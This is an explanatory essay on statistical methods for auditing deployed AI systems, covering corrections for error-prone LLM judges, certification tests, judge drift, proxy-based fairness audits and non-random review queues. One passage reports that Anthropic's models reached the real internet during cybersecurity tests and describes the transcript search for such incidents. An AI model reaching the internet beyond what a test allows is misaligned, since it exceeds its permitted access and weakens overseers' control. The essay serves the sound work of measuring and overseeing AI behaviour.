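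The risk of violation can be estimated from a bell curve centred on 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.31. After the part below zero is discarded, about 27 per cent of the remainder lies above 0.5. Working from the counts with flat priors gives about 24 per cent, so the bell curve is a tolerable approximation. Both estimates fall between the thresholds of 5 and 95 per cent, so the verdict is undetermined. An auditor who took the flags at face value would have estimated a rate of 1.2 per cent, with a standard error of 0.11, and called the violation certain.

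### Why specificity matters most when harm is rare

Four-fifths of the variance in this example comes from estimating the specificity from the 20 false flags among the 2,000 harmless cases. If the specificity were 99.5 per cent instead of 99, the same 120 flags would imply a harmful rate of 0.88 per cent, far above the limit. If it were 98.8 per cent, they would imply a harmful rate of zero, because false flags would account for all of them. Raising the sensitivity from 70 to 90 per cent only lowers the estimate from 0.29 to 0.22 per cent.

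Specificity affects the number of flags far more than sensitivity does because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 400 to one. In 10,000 conversations, changing specificity by half a percentage point changes the number of flags by 50, while changing sensitivity by ten points changes it by two or three.

Running the judge on more conversations therefore helps very little. Increasing the number from 10,000 to a million would only reduce the standard error from 0.31 to 0.28 points. Labelling 8,000 harmless cases instead of 2,000 would reduce it to 0.20.

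False flags distort an estimated rate more as the true rate falls. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses a language-model judge to estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave. The samples contain about 100,000 conversations, and the paper describes rates as low as 0.001 per cent as measurable. At that rate, a sample would contain about one conversation with misbehaviour, and a judge with a specificity of 99.99 per cent would wrongly flag about ten others.

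Sensitivity affects the estimate less but is harder to measure. At a true rate of 0.25 per cent, reviewers would have to read about 40,000 random conversations to find 100 harmful ones, so in practice they collect them from complaints, staff's deliberate attacks on the chatbot, or the judge's earlier flags. Earlier flags are the worst source because they leave out the harmful conversations the judge missed, which makes its sensitivity look higher than it is.

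### Adding a random audit sample

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Reviewers label an audit sample drawn at random from the same population of conversations, and the judge labels it too. The estimate is

the judge's average on the many cases + the average of (human label − judge's label) on the audit sample.

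The correction is the average difference between the reviewers' labels and the judge's, so it accounts for any mixture of false flags and misses. Suppose reviewers label another 2,000 random conversations and find 5 harmful ones, or 0.25 per cent. The judge flags 4 of those 5 and 20 of the other 1,995, or 1.2 per cent of the sample. The reviewers' rate minus the judge's is −0.95 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 1.2 − 0.95 = 0.25 per cent.

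PPI++, a refinement of PPI, adjusts how much weight the judge's labels get. It starts from the reviewers' average and adds λ times the difference between the judge's average on the many cases and its average on the audit sample. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves only the reviewers' average. Here, the variance is lowest when λ is about 0.14.

All of the following estimates use the same 2,000 random labels:

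| Method | Estimated rate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.25% | 0.319 |
| PPI | 0.25% | 0.253 |
| Human labels alone | 0.25% | 0.112 |
| PPI++ | 0.25% | 0.105 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves part of this ordering for large samples. If the audit sample is random, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, and for yes-or-no labels PPI++ with the best λ reaches the smallest variance such data allow.

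Adding the judge's 10,000 labels to the reviewers' labels improves the estimate by only 6 per cent under PPI++ and makes it worse under the other two methods. With 5 harmful conversations in 2,000 and a flat prior on the rate, the risk of violation estimated from human labels alone is about 7 per cent. The original calculation gave 27 per cent and required about the same amount of reading.

Lee and colleagues work out when a judge with the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a better estimate than the same human labels used on their own. In this example, the judge's specificity would have to be above about 99.88 per cent. Even for an event that happens half the time, the easiest case, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than 85 per cent on both. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, was good enough,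 but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

When harm is rare, an operator who can afford 2,000 careful labels on random conversations should usually start with those labels. A judge is still valuable for finding harmful conversations to study. It is also reasonable to use one when the reviewers' labels are old or come from another product, and nobody will pay for a new sample.

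### What has to stay the same

Rogan–Gladen and PPI rely on different assumptions when old labels are reused. Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled cases as in the conversations under audit, but the share of harmful cases can differ. PPI assumes that the average gap between human and judge labels is the same, and a change in the share of harmful cases alters that gap even if the judge has not changed. Lee and colleagues make this their main argument for Rogan–Gladen and confirm it in simulations.

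Suppose the auditor keeps the 2,000 labels from the example and applies them to a later month without labelling anything new:

| What changed since the audit sample | True rate | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Harm rose to 1 per cent | 1.00% | 1.00% | 0.84% | 0.33% |
| The judge's specificity fell to 98.5 per cent | 0.25% | 0.88% | 0.75% | 0.32% |

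PPI++ had the smallest standard error because its estimate depends mostly on the reviewers' labels. Those labels come from an earlier month, so PPI++ would miss a fourfold rise in harm since then. Rogan–Gladen tracks the rise exactly, but it would also indicate a violation if only the judge had got worse. A new random audit sample solves both problems. Without one, the choice between the two methods depends on whether the chatbot or the judge is more likely to have changed.

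Most recent methods in this family have similar conditions. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of PPI to AI evaluation assume that the choice of cases to label does not depend on earlier results, although newer extensions let auditors use those results to choose the next case. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) proposes auditing benchmark answers with a mix of human and machine checking. Its method assumes, among other things, that the checker's behaviour is stable, and it does not fully model human error.

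### Testing a model against the limit

An operator may want a yes-or-no certificate instead of an estimate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the judge's error rates to build a test for this. The test's default assumption is that the model is at or above the limit, and the model is certified only if there is strong enough evidence that it is below the limit.

For the chatbot, the test first converts the limit into a flag rate. If exactly 0.5 per cent of conversations were harmful, the judge would flag 0.01 + 0.79 × 0.005 = 1.395 per cent. The test then subtracts a safety margin of 1.645 standard errors, or 0.41 percentage points, which includes the uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity. It therefore certifies the chatbot only if the judge flags fewer than 0.98 per cent of conversations. The judge flagged 1.2 per cent, so the test does not certify the chatbot.

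A chatbot that never did any harm would pass only slightly more often, and still less than half the time. The judge would mistakenly flag about 100 of its 10,000 conversations. With this judge and these labels, the test can reject bad chatbots but can't reliably pass good ones.

Feng and colleagues' theorem limits the false-certification rate to a chosen level, say 5 per cent, plus an error term that shrinks as the three sample sizes grow. This is weaker than the way they present the method, as guaranteeing 5 per cent in finite samples. They acknowledge that the normal approximation behind the theorem may be poor when failures are rare or calibration sets are very small. This is a serious restriction because safety limits are mostly about rare failures.

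Feng and colleagues ran simulations with 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a limit of 25 per cent, fifty times the limit in the chatbot example. They then tested small language models that classify toxic comments, on the Jigsaw and Hate Speech datasets, and the replies of a chatbot called Alpaca-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful answers. False certifications stayed under control throughout. The test certified more of the compliant models than a test on human labels alone when the judge was good, and fewer when the judge was poor. Tests based on PPI usually did better than either. None of these tests matched a hypothetical one given the judge's exact error rates, a shortfall that Feng and colleagues call the "Oracle Gap".

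Their method has less statistical power, but it describes the judge, which helps an auditor choose between judges or see where more labels are needed. They warn against choosing a judge on the same cases that are later used to measure its error rates, because the chosen judge's measured rates will partly reflect luck. The 5 per cent chance of a false certificate applies to a single test, so an operator who repeats the test every week has a higher chance of getting at least one.

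*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but confines the error rates to a plausible range, by default the 75 per cent credible interval from the human labels. This stops a few odd labels from producing an absurd correction. The method cut the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent, and by up to about 30 per cent when it also split the cases by how confident the judge was. It introduces some bias if the true error rates lie outside the range. That may be acceptable for a developer tracking progress, but is less so for a regulator who needs a reliable interval.

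### When the judge errs more for one group

A correction that is right on average can be badly wrong for each group. Suppose equal numbers of people write to the chatbot in a standard dialect and in another dialect, and 0.25 per cent of conversations in each are harmful. The judge mislabels some ordinary expressions in the second dialect as abuse, so its specificity is 99 per cent for the first and 98 per cent for the second. It flags 1.2 per cent of conversations in the first and 2.2 per cent in the second. An auditor who corrects both with the average specificity of 98.5 per cent estimates the rate of harmful conversations as −0.39 per cent, in effect zero, for the standard dialect and 0.89 per cent for the other. The overall estimate is right, but the difference between the groups comes entirely from the judge's errors.

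In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same failure on real data when comparing two models instead of two groups of users. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, its J was only 0.09 for those by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for those by Qwen 2.5 7B. Applying one set of error rates to two models can even reverse the result, and in one of Fiedler's comparisons it made the more accurate model look clearly less accurate. The formula divides any mismatch by J, so weak judges magnify it. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J with its interval, before anyone relies on a shared correction.

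There is less evidence on whether classifiers are equally accurate for different groups of users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, checked a classifier that sorts conversations into work, coursework and personal use. Its accuracy was 84 per cent for Nigeria and 94 per cent for India. Only about 50 conversations were checked per country, so the ten-point gap has a standard error of about six points and could be due to chance. Another classifier in the study, for messages in which users express themselves, found 78 per cent of the true cases, but only 35 per cent of the messages it flagged were correct. It therefore reported more than twice the true number, and the study rightly treats its count as an upper bound.

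The straightforward remedy is to measure the judge's errors separately for every group, but this quickly uses up the available labels. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) gives an example in which a classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of positive cases in one group and 90 per cent in another. The smaller group is a fifth of the data, and a fifth of each group is positive. Estimating the gap of five percentage points to within one point, with 95 per cent probability, takes at least 96,000 labelled cases.

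Ji and colleagues also use unlabelled cases. Many classifiers give each case a score between 0 and 1. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, 90 per cent of cases with a score of 0.9 would be positive, and an auditor could work out the classifier's accuracy for a group from the scores alone. Real scores are not perfectly calibrated, so Ji and colleagues use the labelled cases to fit a correction curve for each group, then apply it to the unlabelled ones. Repeating this for many plausible curves gives a posterior distribution for the gap between groups, which an auditor can use to calculate the risk of violation.

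On public datasets, including Adult (incomes) and COMPAS, the method gave more accurate estimates than labels alone, in some cases with as few as 20 labels. But it depends on the curves having the right shape. For groups with few labels, it also uses data from the other groups, assuming that their curves are similar. If the classifier errs in an unusual way for one small group, that assumption will tend to hide the error.

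### When reviewers disagree

All these methods treat the careful human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues say so, and assume that reviewers either agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure. Reviewers may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because the rule is vague, and the two cases need different treatment.

More checking can correct reviewers' slips. If a reviewer wrongly marks one harmless conversation in 200 as harmful, an audit sample of 2,000 will contain about 10 false positives on top of the 5 real cases, which triples the estimate. So few conversations are marked harmful that a second reviewer can check them all with little effort. Finding the harmful conversations that the first reviewer missed takes more work, because someone has to reread a sample of the rest.

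More checking does not help if the rule is vague. A stricter reviewer might read the same rule and count as harmful 10 of the 20 conversations that the judge flagged and the other reviewers called harmless, perhaps because the chatbot described a dangerous diet without recommending it. Changing those 10 decisions out of 2,100 would raise the judge's specificity to 99.5 per cent and its sensitivity to 82 per cent. The estimated rate of harm would rise from 0.25 per cent, which is half the limit, to 0.86 per cent, which is well above it.

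Disagreement on this scale is common when the categories are psychological. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, compared its language-model judge with each human annotator separately on 300 exchanges. The results for the chatbot's "emotional validation" imply that one annotator used the label about twice as often as the other. A single accuracy figure against merged labels would have hidden this difference. In the same audit, changing the judge model altered three to five times as many labels as showing the judge four times as much of the conversation.

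Calculating the risk of violation under each reading of the rule is more honest than taking a majority vote, which would produce a single number that depended on who sat on the panel. If the strict and lenient readings lead to the same verdict, the vagueness does not matter. If they don't, the auditor should send the borderline cases back to whoever wrote the rule, because deciding what counts as harm is not a statistical question.

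### When users change their wording

A judge's measured error rates apply to the language people used when reviewers labelled the cases. Suppose that teenagers adopt new code words for self-harm that the judge does not recognise, and its sensitivity falls from 80 to 40 per cent. Over the same period, the true rate of harmful conversations doubles to 0.5 per cent. The judge now catches 20 of the 50 harmful conversations in every 10,000 and still adds about 100 false flags. The total is again 120, so a correction that uses the old error rates still gives 0.25 per cent, half the true rate.

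In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Thinking to judge about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive models. For the median type of misbehaviour, the measured rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. The operator was changing its instructions to the models, and users' habits shift with the seasons and the news, which could explain some of the variation. Some could equally come from the judge, since its prompts stayed fixed and nobody relabelled a sample each week.

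Williams and colleagues also tested whether a simulation could forecast these rates. They had a model answer conversations recorded under an earlier model, then used the same judge to compare how often it misbehaved in the simulation and in real use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had changed the method after the model's release. Their tests of the three earlier models were entirely retrospective. Close agreement is good evidence that the simulation resembles real use, but not that the judge is accurate, because adding the same number of false flags to any two rates makes them look more alike. If misbehaviour doubles from 5 to 10 cases per 100,000 and the judge adds 20 false flags each time, the measured rate rises only from 25 to 30.

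Regular random audits are the only general protection against changes in the judge's accuracy, but modest audits can easily miss small changes. If the specificity fell from 99 to 98.5 per cent, the expected number of false flags in 2,000 harmless conversations would rise from 20 to 30, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. Reviewers can also write test conversations in new slang as it appears. These show whether the judge has a blind spot, but not how often it causes errors in real users' conversations.

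### A published rate and its error bar

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give one of the most careful published estimates for a chatbot in use. They examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from a week in December 2025. In 0.048 per cent of them (95 per cent interval 0.045 to 0.052), they report signs that a user had come to hold a distorted belief and acted on it.

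That interval accounts only for sampling error. To label the conversations, a cheap language model first screened out those that seemed irrelevant, and a stronger one rated the rest. In a separate check on conversations that users had rated, the screening model discarded about 12 per cent of those that the stronger model classified as moderately or severely risky. If it discarded the same share of conversations involving distorted beliefs, the true rate would be about 0.054 per cent, which is already outside the interval.

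In a test on 50 conversations, the stronger model's ratings of risk exactly matched human labels in 74 per cent of comparisons. For the rarer category of beliefs that users had acted on, Sharma and colleagues had only a handful of confirmed examples, and adjusted the model's instructions until its answers agreed with their own. They argue that a model prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones when it scanned the larger dataset. That makes a high error rate unlikely, but even a very low one could distort the estimate, which is based on about 720 flagged conversations. If the model had wrongly flagged 300 of the 1.5 million conversations, correcting for those mistakes would cut the estimate by two-fifths. To rule out an error rate that low by the rule of three, the model would have to check about 15,000 conversations that people had labelled harmless and flag none of them.

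## Measuring fairness when people's group is guessed

When the records do not give people's groups, auditors usually guess them from a *proxy*, which is other recorded information such as a name or an address. Wrong guesses can hide a violation or create the appearance of one.

### Why the records lack people's groups

US law forbids lenders from discriminating by race but generally bars them from asking about race, except for mortgages. Health insurers lack race data on most members because collecting it is expensive and people fear discrimination, according to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019). Other institutions never asked for demographic data, asked but were refused, or kept inconsistent records, as *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out.

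Regulators have nevertheless brought cases using guessed groups. Kallus and colleagues report that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, relied on them in an analysis of Ally Bank's car loans that led to a $98 million settlement. Critics doubted that guesses could support penalties that large. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) reports that the practice is now spreading to insurance, where it appears in Colorado's draft testing rules.

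### From a surname and an address to a probability

The Bureau used *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), the standard method in the United States. It starts with a census table that gives the share of people with each surname who belong to each group. It then adjusts those shares for the person's address:

P(group | surname, address) = P(group | surname) × P(address | group) / (the sum of the same product over all groups).

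Suppose there are only two groups, and 30 per cent of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 70 per cent to group A. Of every 100,000 members of B, 20 live in her neighbourhood, compared with only 5 of every 100,000 members of A. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.30 × 20 = 6 for B and 0.70 × 5 = 3.5 for A, so the probability that she belongs to B is 6/(6 + 3.5), or 63 per cent. Based on her surname alone, she would have seemed more likely to belong to A. A later version of the method adds first names in the same way.

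The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, which is only roughly true. Relatives often share a surname and live near each other. The groups are also broad. The census has a single "Asian" category, for example, and *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) points out that an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than others in that category to live in the eastern states.

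The census table covers only surnames that occur at least 100 times, and most countries have no such table. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces it with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. The lists are misleading on their own. For example, "Lee" is on the Asian list, but most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black. The method corrects the probabilities by comparing where different kinds of names are common with where each group lives. It performed about as well as BISG on US voter files and could also predict the religious sect of Lebanese voters.

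An auditor can guess sex from first names in much the same way. Names and addresses reveal very little about disability, so the auditor usually has to ask people whether they have one.

### How guessing hides a violation

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for jobs, and a hiring tool selects 30 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. The ratio is 0.67, well below the limit of 0.8. The auditor does not know anyone's group and assigns each applicant to the likelier one. If 85 per cent of the people assigned to each group belong there, the measured rates are

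- assigned to A: 0.85 × 30 + 0.15 × 20 = 28.5 per cent
- assigned to B: 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × 30 = 21.5 per cent.

The measured ratio is 0.75, so the tool still fails. If only 75 per cent of the people assigned to each group belong to it, the measured rates are 27.5 and 22.5 per cent, the ratio is 0.82, and the tool appears to pass. It appears to pass whenever that share is below about 78 per cent.

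Chasalow and colleagues prove the general rule for people living in one area:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of A labels that are wrong − share of B labels that are wrong).

The measured gap shrinks even if the auditor knows every probability exactly, because the error comes from treating someone with a 63 per cent probability of belonging to a group as a definite member.

Error rates of this size are realistic. Xin and colleagues tested the version of BISG that uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. Of the voters it labelled white, 86.1 per cent had said they were white, but only 73.9 per cent of those it labelled Black had said they were Black. It labelled nearly a third of the Black voters as white.

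The rule assumes that, within each true group, the tool selects mislabelled people at the same rate as correctly labelled ones. An auditor who accepts this and knows the error rates can correct the measured gap. With 75 per cent accuracy, the measured gap is 5 percentage points, and dividing it by 0.5 gives the true gap of 10. But the division also doubles the standard error, so the auditor needs about four times as many applicants to match the precision possible with known groups.

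### The same records with a different truth

The assumption often fails because BISG uses people's addresses, and where people live affects many decisions about them. Suppose the 2,000 applicants come equally from two districts. Group A makes up 85 per cent of applicants from the first district, and group B 85 per cent from the second. The auditor guesses each applicant's group from the district alone. The tool selects 28.5 per cent of applicants from the first district and 21.5 per cent from the second, whatever their group, perhaps because it favours certain schools.

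The true selection rates are 0.85 × 28.5 + 0.15 × 21.5 = 27.45 per cent for A and 22.55 per cent for B. Their ratio is 0.82, so the tool complies. But the auditor measures 28.5 and 21.5 per cent, as in the first example, and reports a ratio of 0.75. The proxy is right 85 per cent of the time in both cases, so knowing its accuracy does not help the auditor tell the two tools apart.

Xin and colleagues found both kinds of distortion in one dataset. They matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. By stated race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters did. With guessed race, the gap rose to $3.42. Mixing alone would have reduced it to $1.71, but the proxy's errors were related to local prices. For Asian voters, using guessed race shrank the gap from $2.04 to $1.77. Because these average premiums depended on address more than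 most decisions do, the exaggeration may be smaller in audits of individual decisions.

### Working with probabilities instead of labels

An auditor can avoid assigning people to groups by counting each applicant partly towards each one. The *weighted* selection rate for group B is

(sum of the probabilities of B among selected applicants) / (sum of the probabilities of B among all applicants).

Averaging people's probabilities of belonging to each group gives better estimates of group sizes than assigning everyone to their most likely group. Chasalow and colleagues found that, among Florida voters, assigning everyone to their most likely race overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points, and averaging the probabilities reduced the error to 1.4 points.

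Weighting does not necessarily give a better estimate of the gap than assigning people to groups. It is correct if selection is unrelated to group among people with the same name, address and other recorded characteristics. McCartan and colleagues suggest this is more plausible when a manager sees applications only on paper. In the two-district example, weighting gives the right ratio, 0.82. In the first example, where the tool treats the groups differently, weighting estimates the gap at 4.9 points when the true gap is 10, which is worse than the 7 points from assigning people to groups.

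McCartan and colleagues found that the most popular estimator using BISG alone put the gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration in North Carolina at 24.1 percentage points, when the true gap was 54.6. Their method, BIRDiE, estimated it at 48.5. BIRDiE assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same group who live in the same area and share the other recorded characteristics. That assumption would be wrong for a hiring tool that reacts to the names themselves.

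### Bounds that need fewer assumptions

Kallus and colleagues make neither assumption, and calculate every gap that is compatible with the data. The auditor has one dataset with decisions and proxies, and another with groups and proxies, but cannot match individuals between them. Among people with the same proxy, the share who are both in group B and selected has two limits:

- it is at least (share selected + share in B − 1), or zero if that is negative
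- it is at most the smaller of the two shares.

In the second district, 21.5 per cent of applicants are selected and 85 per cent belong to B, so between 6.5 and 21.5 per cent are both selected and in B. In the first district, the range is 0 to 15 per cent. Across both districts, B's selection rate could be anywhere from 6.5 to 36.5 per cent, and its ratio to A's from 0.15 to 2.70. These *bounds*, the range of values compatible with the data, are correct but too wide to be useful here.

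The bounds were also wide for the 14,903 mortgage applications that Kallus and colleagues studied. Using county and income as proxies for race, they could not rule out a gap of zero. Better proxies give narrower bounds. For 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, they used genetic variants linked to race as proxies. The bounds showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, a dosing formula was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others.

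Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, narrow the bounds with a small sample of people whose group is known. They calculate two estimates for the whole dataset. One is the weighted gap. The other is the slope of a regression of the outcome on the probability of belonging to the group, which in the example is 7 points of selection divided by 0.7 of probability, or 10 points. The true gap lies between the two if both of these conditions hold on average:

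- among people with the same probability of being in B, those who really are in B are selected less often
- among people who really are in the same group, those with a higher probability of being in B are selected less often.

The method uses the small sample to check the conditions. Elzayn and colleagues tested it on a model that predicted whether people would vote. In each of six US states, they used data on 150,000 voters and treated race as known for only 1,500. Their bounds always contained the true gap, allowing for sampling error, and were on average 3.8 times narrower than those of Kallus and colleagues. Their bounds also almost always showed which group had the higher rate.

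All the methods can be compared on the same records, with measured rates of 28.5 and 21.5 per cent and 85 per cent accuracy:

| Method | Assumption about selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Assign to the likelier group | None, but treats every guess as correct | 0.75 |
| Weight by probability | Unrelated to true group among people with the same probability | 0.82 |
| Regression slope | Unrelated to the probability within each true group | 0.67 |
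| Elzayn and colleagues | Both conditions above hold | 0.67 to 0.82 |
| Kallus and colleagues | None | 0.15 to 2.70 |

Even the narrower bounds contain the limit of 0.8, so they can't show whether the tool violates it, however many applicants there are. The sample with known groups may be enough on its own to decide. If it contains 750 random applicants from each group, and the tool selects 30 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio is 0.56 to 0.80, and the probability of a violation is about 98 per cent under a flat prior on the log ratio. The bounds are more useful when one group is small and the sample contains few of its members.

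### When the group is known but a qualification is guessed

Some fairness limits compare only similar people, such as qualified applicants from each group. An auditor may know everyone's group but have to guess who is qualified. *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (Prost, Awasthi and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem. Its results do not apply to guessed group membership, where the sources of error are harder to separate.

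Two error rates matter within each group: the share of people classed as qualified who are not, and the share of qualified people whom the classifier misses. If neither exceeds 10 per cent in either group, the measured gap is within 20 percentage points of the true one. That margin is too wide to be much use when the gap is 10 points.

Prost and colleagues tighten the bound by considering how the errors are distributed. Let a be the largest error rate, w the largest difference between the two error rates within a group, and d the largest difference between the groups in the same error rate. The error in the gap is then at most

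2 × min(a, w, d) + ε₂(2a + w) + ε₁w.

ε₁ is how much selection rates can differ, within a group, between people wrongly classed as qualified and qualified people whom the classifier missed. ε₂ is how far the gap between groups can differ from a common value across the combinations of true and guessed qualification. In one simulated setting, a = 0.10, w = 0.05 and d = 0.02. If ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.2, the bound is 0.10, half the original. The bound is smaller mostly for classifiers that make similar errors in both groups. Even with a bound of 10 percentage points, a measured gap of 10 points might not be real, although typical errors in the simulations were much smaller than the worst case.

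### Asking people instead

Guessing someone's race or religion is intrusive, particularly if that person has declined to state it, and a file of guessed religious sects could endanger the people in it if someone hostile obtained it. The guesses are also less accurate for some people than others. BISG tends to misclassify people who live mainly among another group, and guessing sex from first names provides no category for people who are neither male nor female.

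Auditors can reply that they need only totals and can delete the individual probabilities afterwards. This reduces the privacy risk but doesn't help people whose group the proxy guesses wrong. If a tool treats Black applicants in mostly white areas badly, an audit that counts many of them as white will underestimate the harm.

Sometimes it is more useful to compare groups other than the protected ones. For a classifier of toxic comments, dialect may matter more than race, according to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field. An auditor can often identify dialect from the text, without guessing the writer's race. A legal audit may still have to examine protected groups.

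**Voluntary surveys** let people describe themselves. Elzayn and colleagues report that Meta has begun asking some users for demographic information this way. If a random tenth of applicants answer, the interval around the estimate is about 3.2 times as wide as it would be if everyone answered. If applicants' willingness to answer is related to whether they are selected, the estimate is also biased. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* argues that auditors with missing labels should also publish how much their results ordinarily vary. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a changed conclusion comes from the missing labels or from noise.

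**Trusted third parties** can hold the group data, link them to the decisions and give the company only the comparison between groups. Xin and colleagues consider this more reliable than guessing in many cases. If the records match well, the estimate loses little precision. Failed matches shrink the sample, and wrong matches put some people in the wrong group, as guessing does. If the third party links one record in ten to a random person, the measured gap shrinks by about a tenth.

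With **encrypted computation**, no single organisation needs to see the answers. In a simple version, software codes each applicant as 1 if they are in group B and 0 if not, then splits the code into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. The employer stores one number and a survey company stores the other. Each adds up its numbers for the selected applicants, and the sum of the two totals is the exact number of selected applicants from group B.

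The encryption itself does not reduce precision, but exact counts can expose individuals in small groups, so the organisations may add random noise to them. In the earlier hiring example, where the tool selected 46 applicants from group B, adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 to that count would widen the interval by about 27 per cent. With ten times as many applicants, the same noise would widen it by 3 per cent.

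Applicants can also add the noise themselves through *randomised response*. Each one flips two coins in private and names the wrong group if both land heads. A quarter of the answers are then false, and nobody else can tell which. With two equal groups, correcting for this takes about four times as many applicants as truthful answers would, the same as correcting a proxy that is right 75 per cent of the time. Unlike with a proxy, the auditor knows the error rate in advance, and the errors are unrelated to selection if people follow the instructions.

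## When the cases checked are not a random sample

Most of the corrections so far rely on a random sample of conversations, applicants or people willing to state their group, but much of the checking that companies do is not random. Reviewers read replies that a classifier scored as suspicious, only a few users complain, and a lender learns only whether the people it lent to repay. The model or its users determine which cases are checked, usually in a way that is related to what the auditor wants to measure.

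### A review queue filled by a score

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 replies in a week, and the operator allows at most 0.5 per cent of them to break its rules. A judge scores every reply for how suspicious it looks. Reviewers who make no mistakes then read the 1,000 highest-scoring replies and find 300 breaches.

The 30 per cent found in the queue is far too high as an estimate of the overall rate, because the judge picked out the worst replies. Dividing the 300 breaches by all 100,000 replies gives 0.30 per cent, but this is only a minimum, because it counts the 99,000 unread replies as harmless.

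Reviewers can fill the gap by reading a random sample of the rest. If 2,000 of those replies contain 2 breaches, or 0.1 per cent, the 99,000 contain about 99. Adding the 300 already found gives a total of about 399, or 0.40 per cent. The 300 are certain, but the 99 is an estimate based on two cases. An exact 95 per cent interval for 2 in 2,000 runs from 0.012 to 0.36 per cent, so the total could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.66 per cent. The risk of violation is 23 per cent with a flat prior on the rate among the unread replies and 15 per cent with Jeffreys' prior, so the verdict is undetermined under both.

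Reviewers could settle this by reading more replies chosen at random. If they read 10,000 of the lower-scoring replies and found 10 breaches, the range would narrow to 0.35–0.48 per cent and the risk would fall to about 1 per cent.

The queue is still useful because it makes the estimate more precise. Reading the queue and the first random sample gives a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. Reading 3,000 replies drawn at random from all 100,000 would take the same effort but give a standard error of 0.12 percentage points.

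Testing a judge only on cases it flagged inflates its measured sensitivity, which medical researchers call *verification bias*. Here the random sample shows that the queue contained about 300 of 399 breaches, a sensitivity of 75 per cent (range 46 to 96).

Changes in users' wording also distort trends in the queue. If new phrasing keeps 100 breaches out of the queue, reviewers find 200 instead of 300, and breaches appear to have fallen by a third although the true number has not changed.

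Anthropic ran a much larger search of this kind after discovering that its models had reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic, a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is only weak evidence that it missed nothing. A search that caught half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time, and the known incidents may have been the easiest to find. Reading transcripts at random would hardly help with events this rare. Planting realistic invented incidents among the transcripts would better measure the search's sensitivity.

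### Weighting by the chance of being checked

The estimate of 399 breaches is an example of *inverse-probability weighting*, which counts each checked case as 1 divided by its probability of being checked. Reviewers were certain to read every reply in the queue, so each counts once. They read 2,000 of the other 99,000, so each of those counts 49.5 times:

300 × 1 + 2 × 49.5 = 399.

Weighting each breach found by one over its chance of being read gives the correct total on average, because a breach with a one-in-fifty chance turns up in one sample out of fifty and then counts as fifty breaches. The same formula works when the chance of review rises gradually with the score. But very small probabilities make the estimate erratic. If reviewers read one in a thousand low-scoring replies, a single breach found among them adds 1,000 to the total.

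An auditor who draws the sample knows each case's probability of being checked, but nobody sets the probability that a user will report a harmful reply. Suppose adults report 20 per cent of the harmful replies they receive and teenagers report 5 per cent. The operator gets 40 valid reports from adults and 10 from teenagers, which makes it look as if adults receive four times as many harmful replies. Weighting each adult's report by 5 and each teenager's by 20 gives 200 harmful replies for each group. The auditor could estimate the two reporting rates by taking a random sample of replies and checking what share of the harmful ones users reported, but the sample would need to contain many harmful replies, especially ones sent to teenagers.

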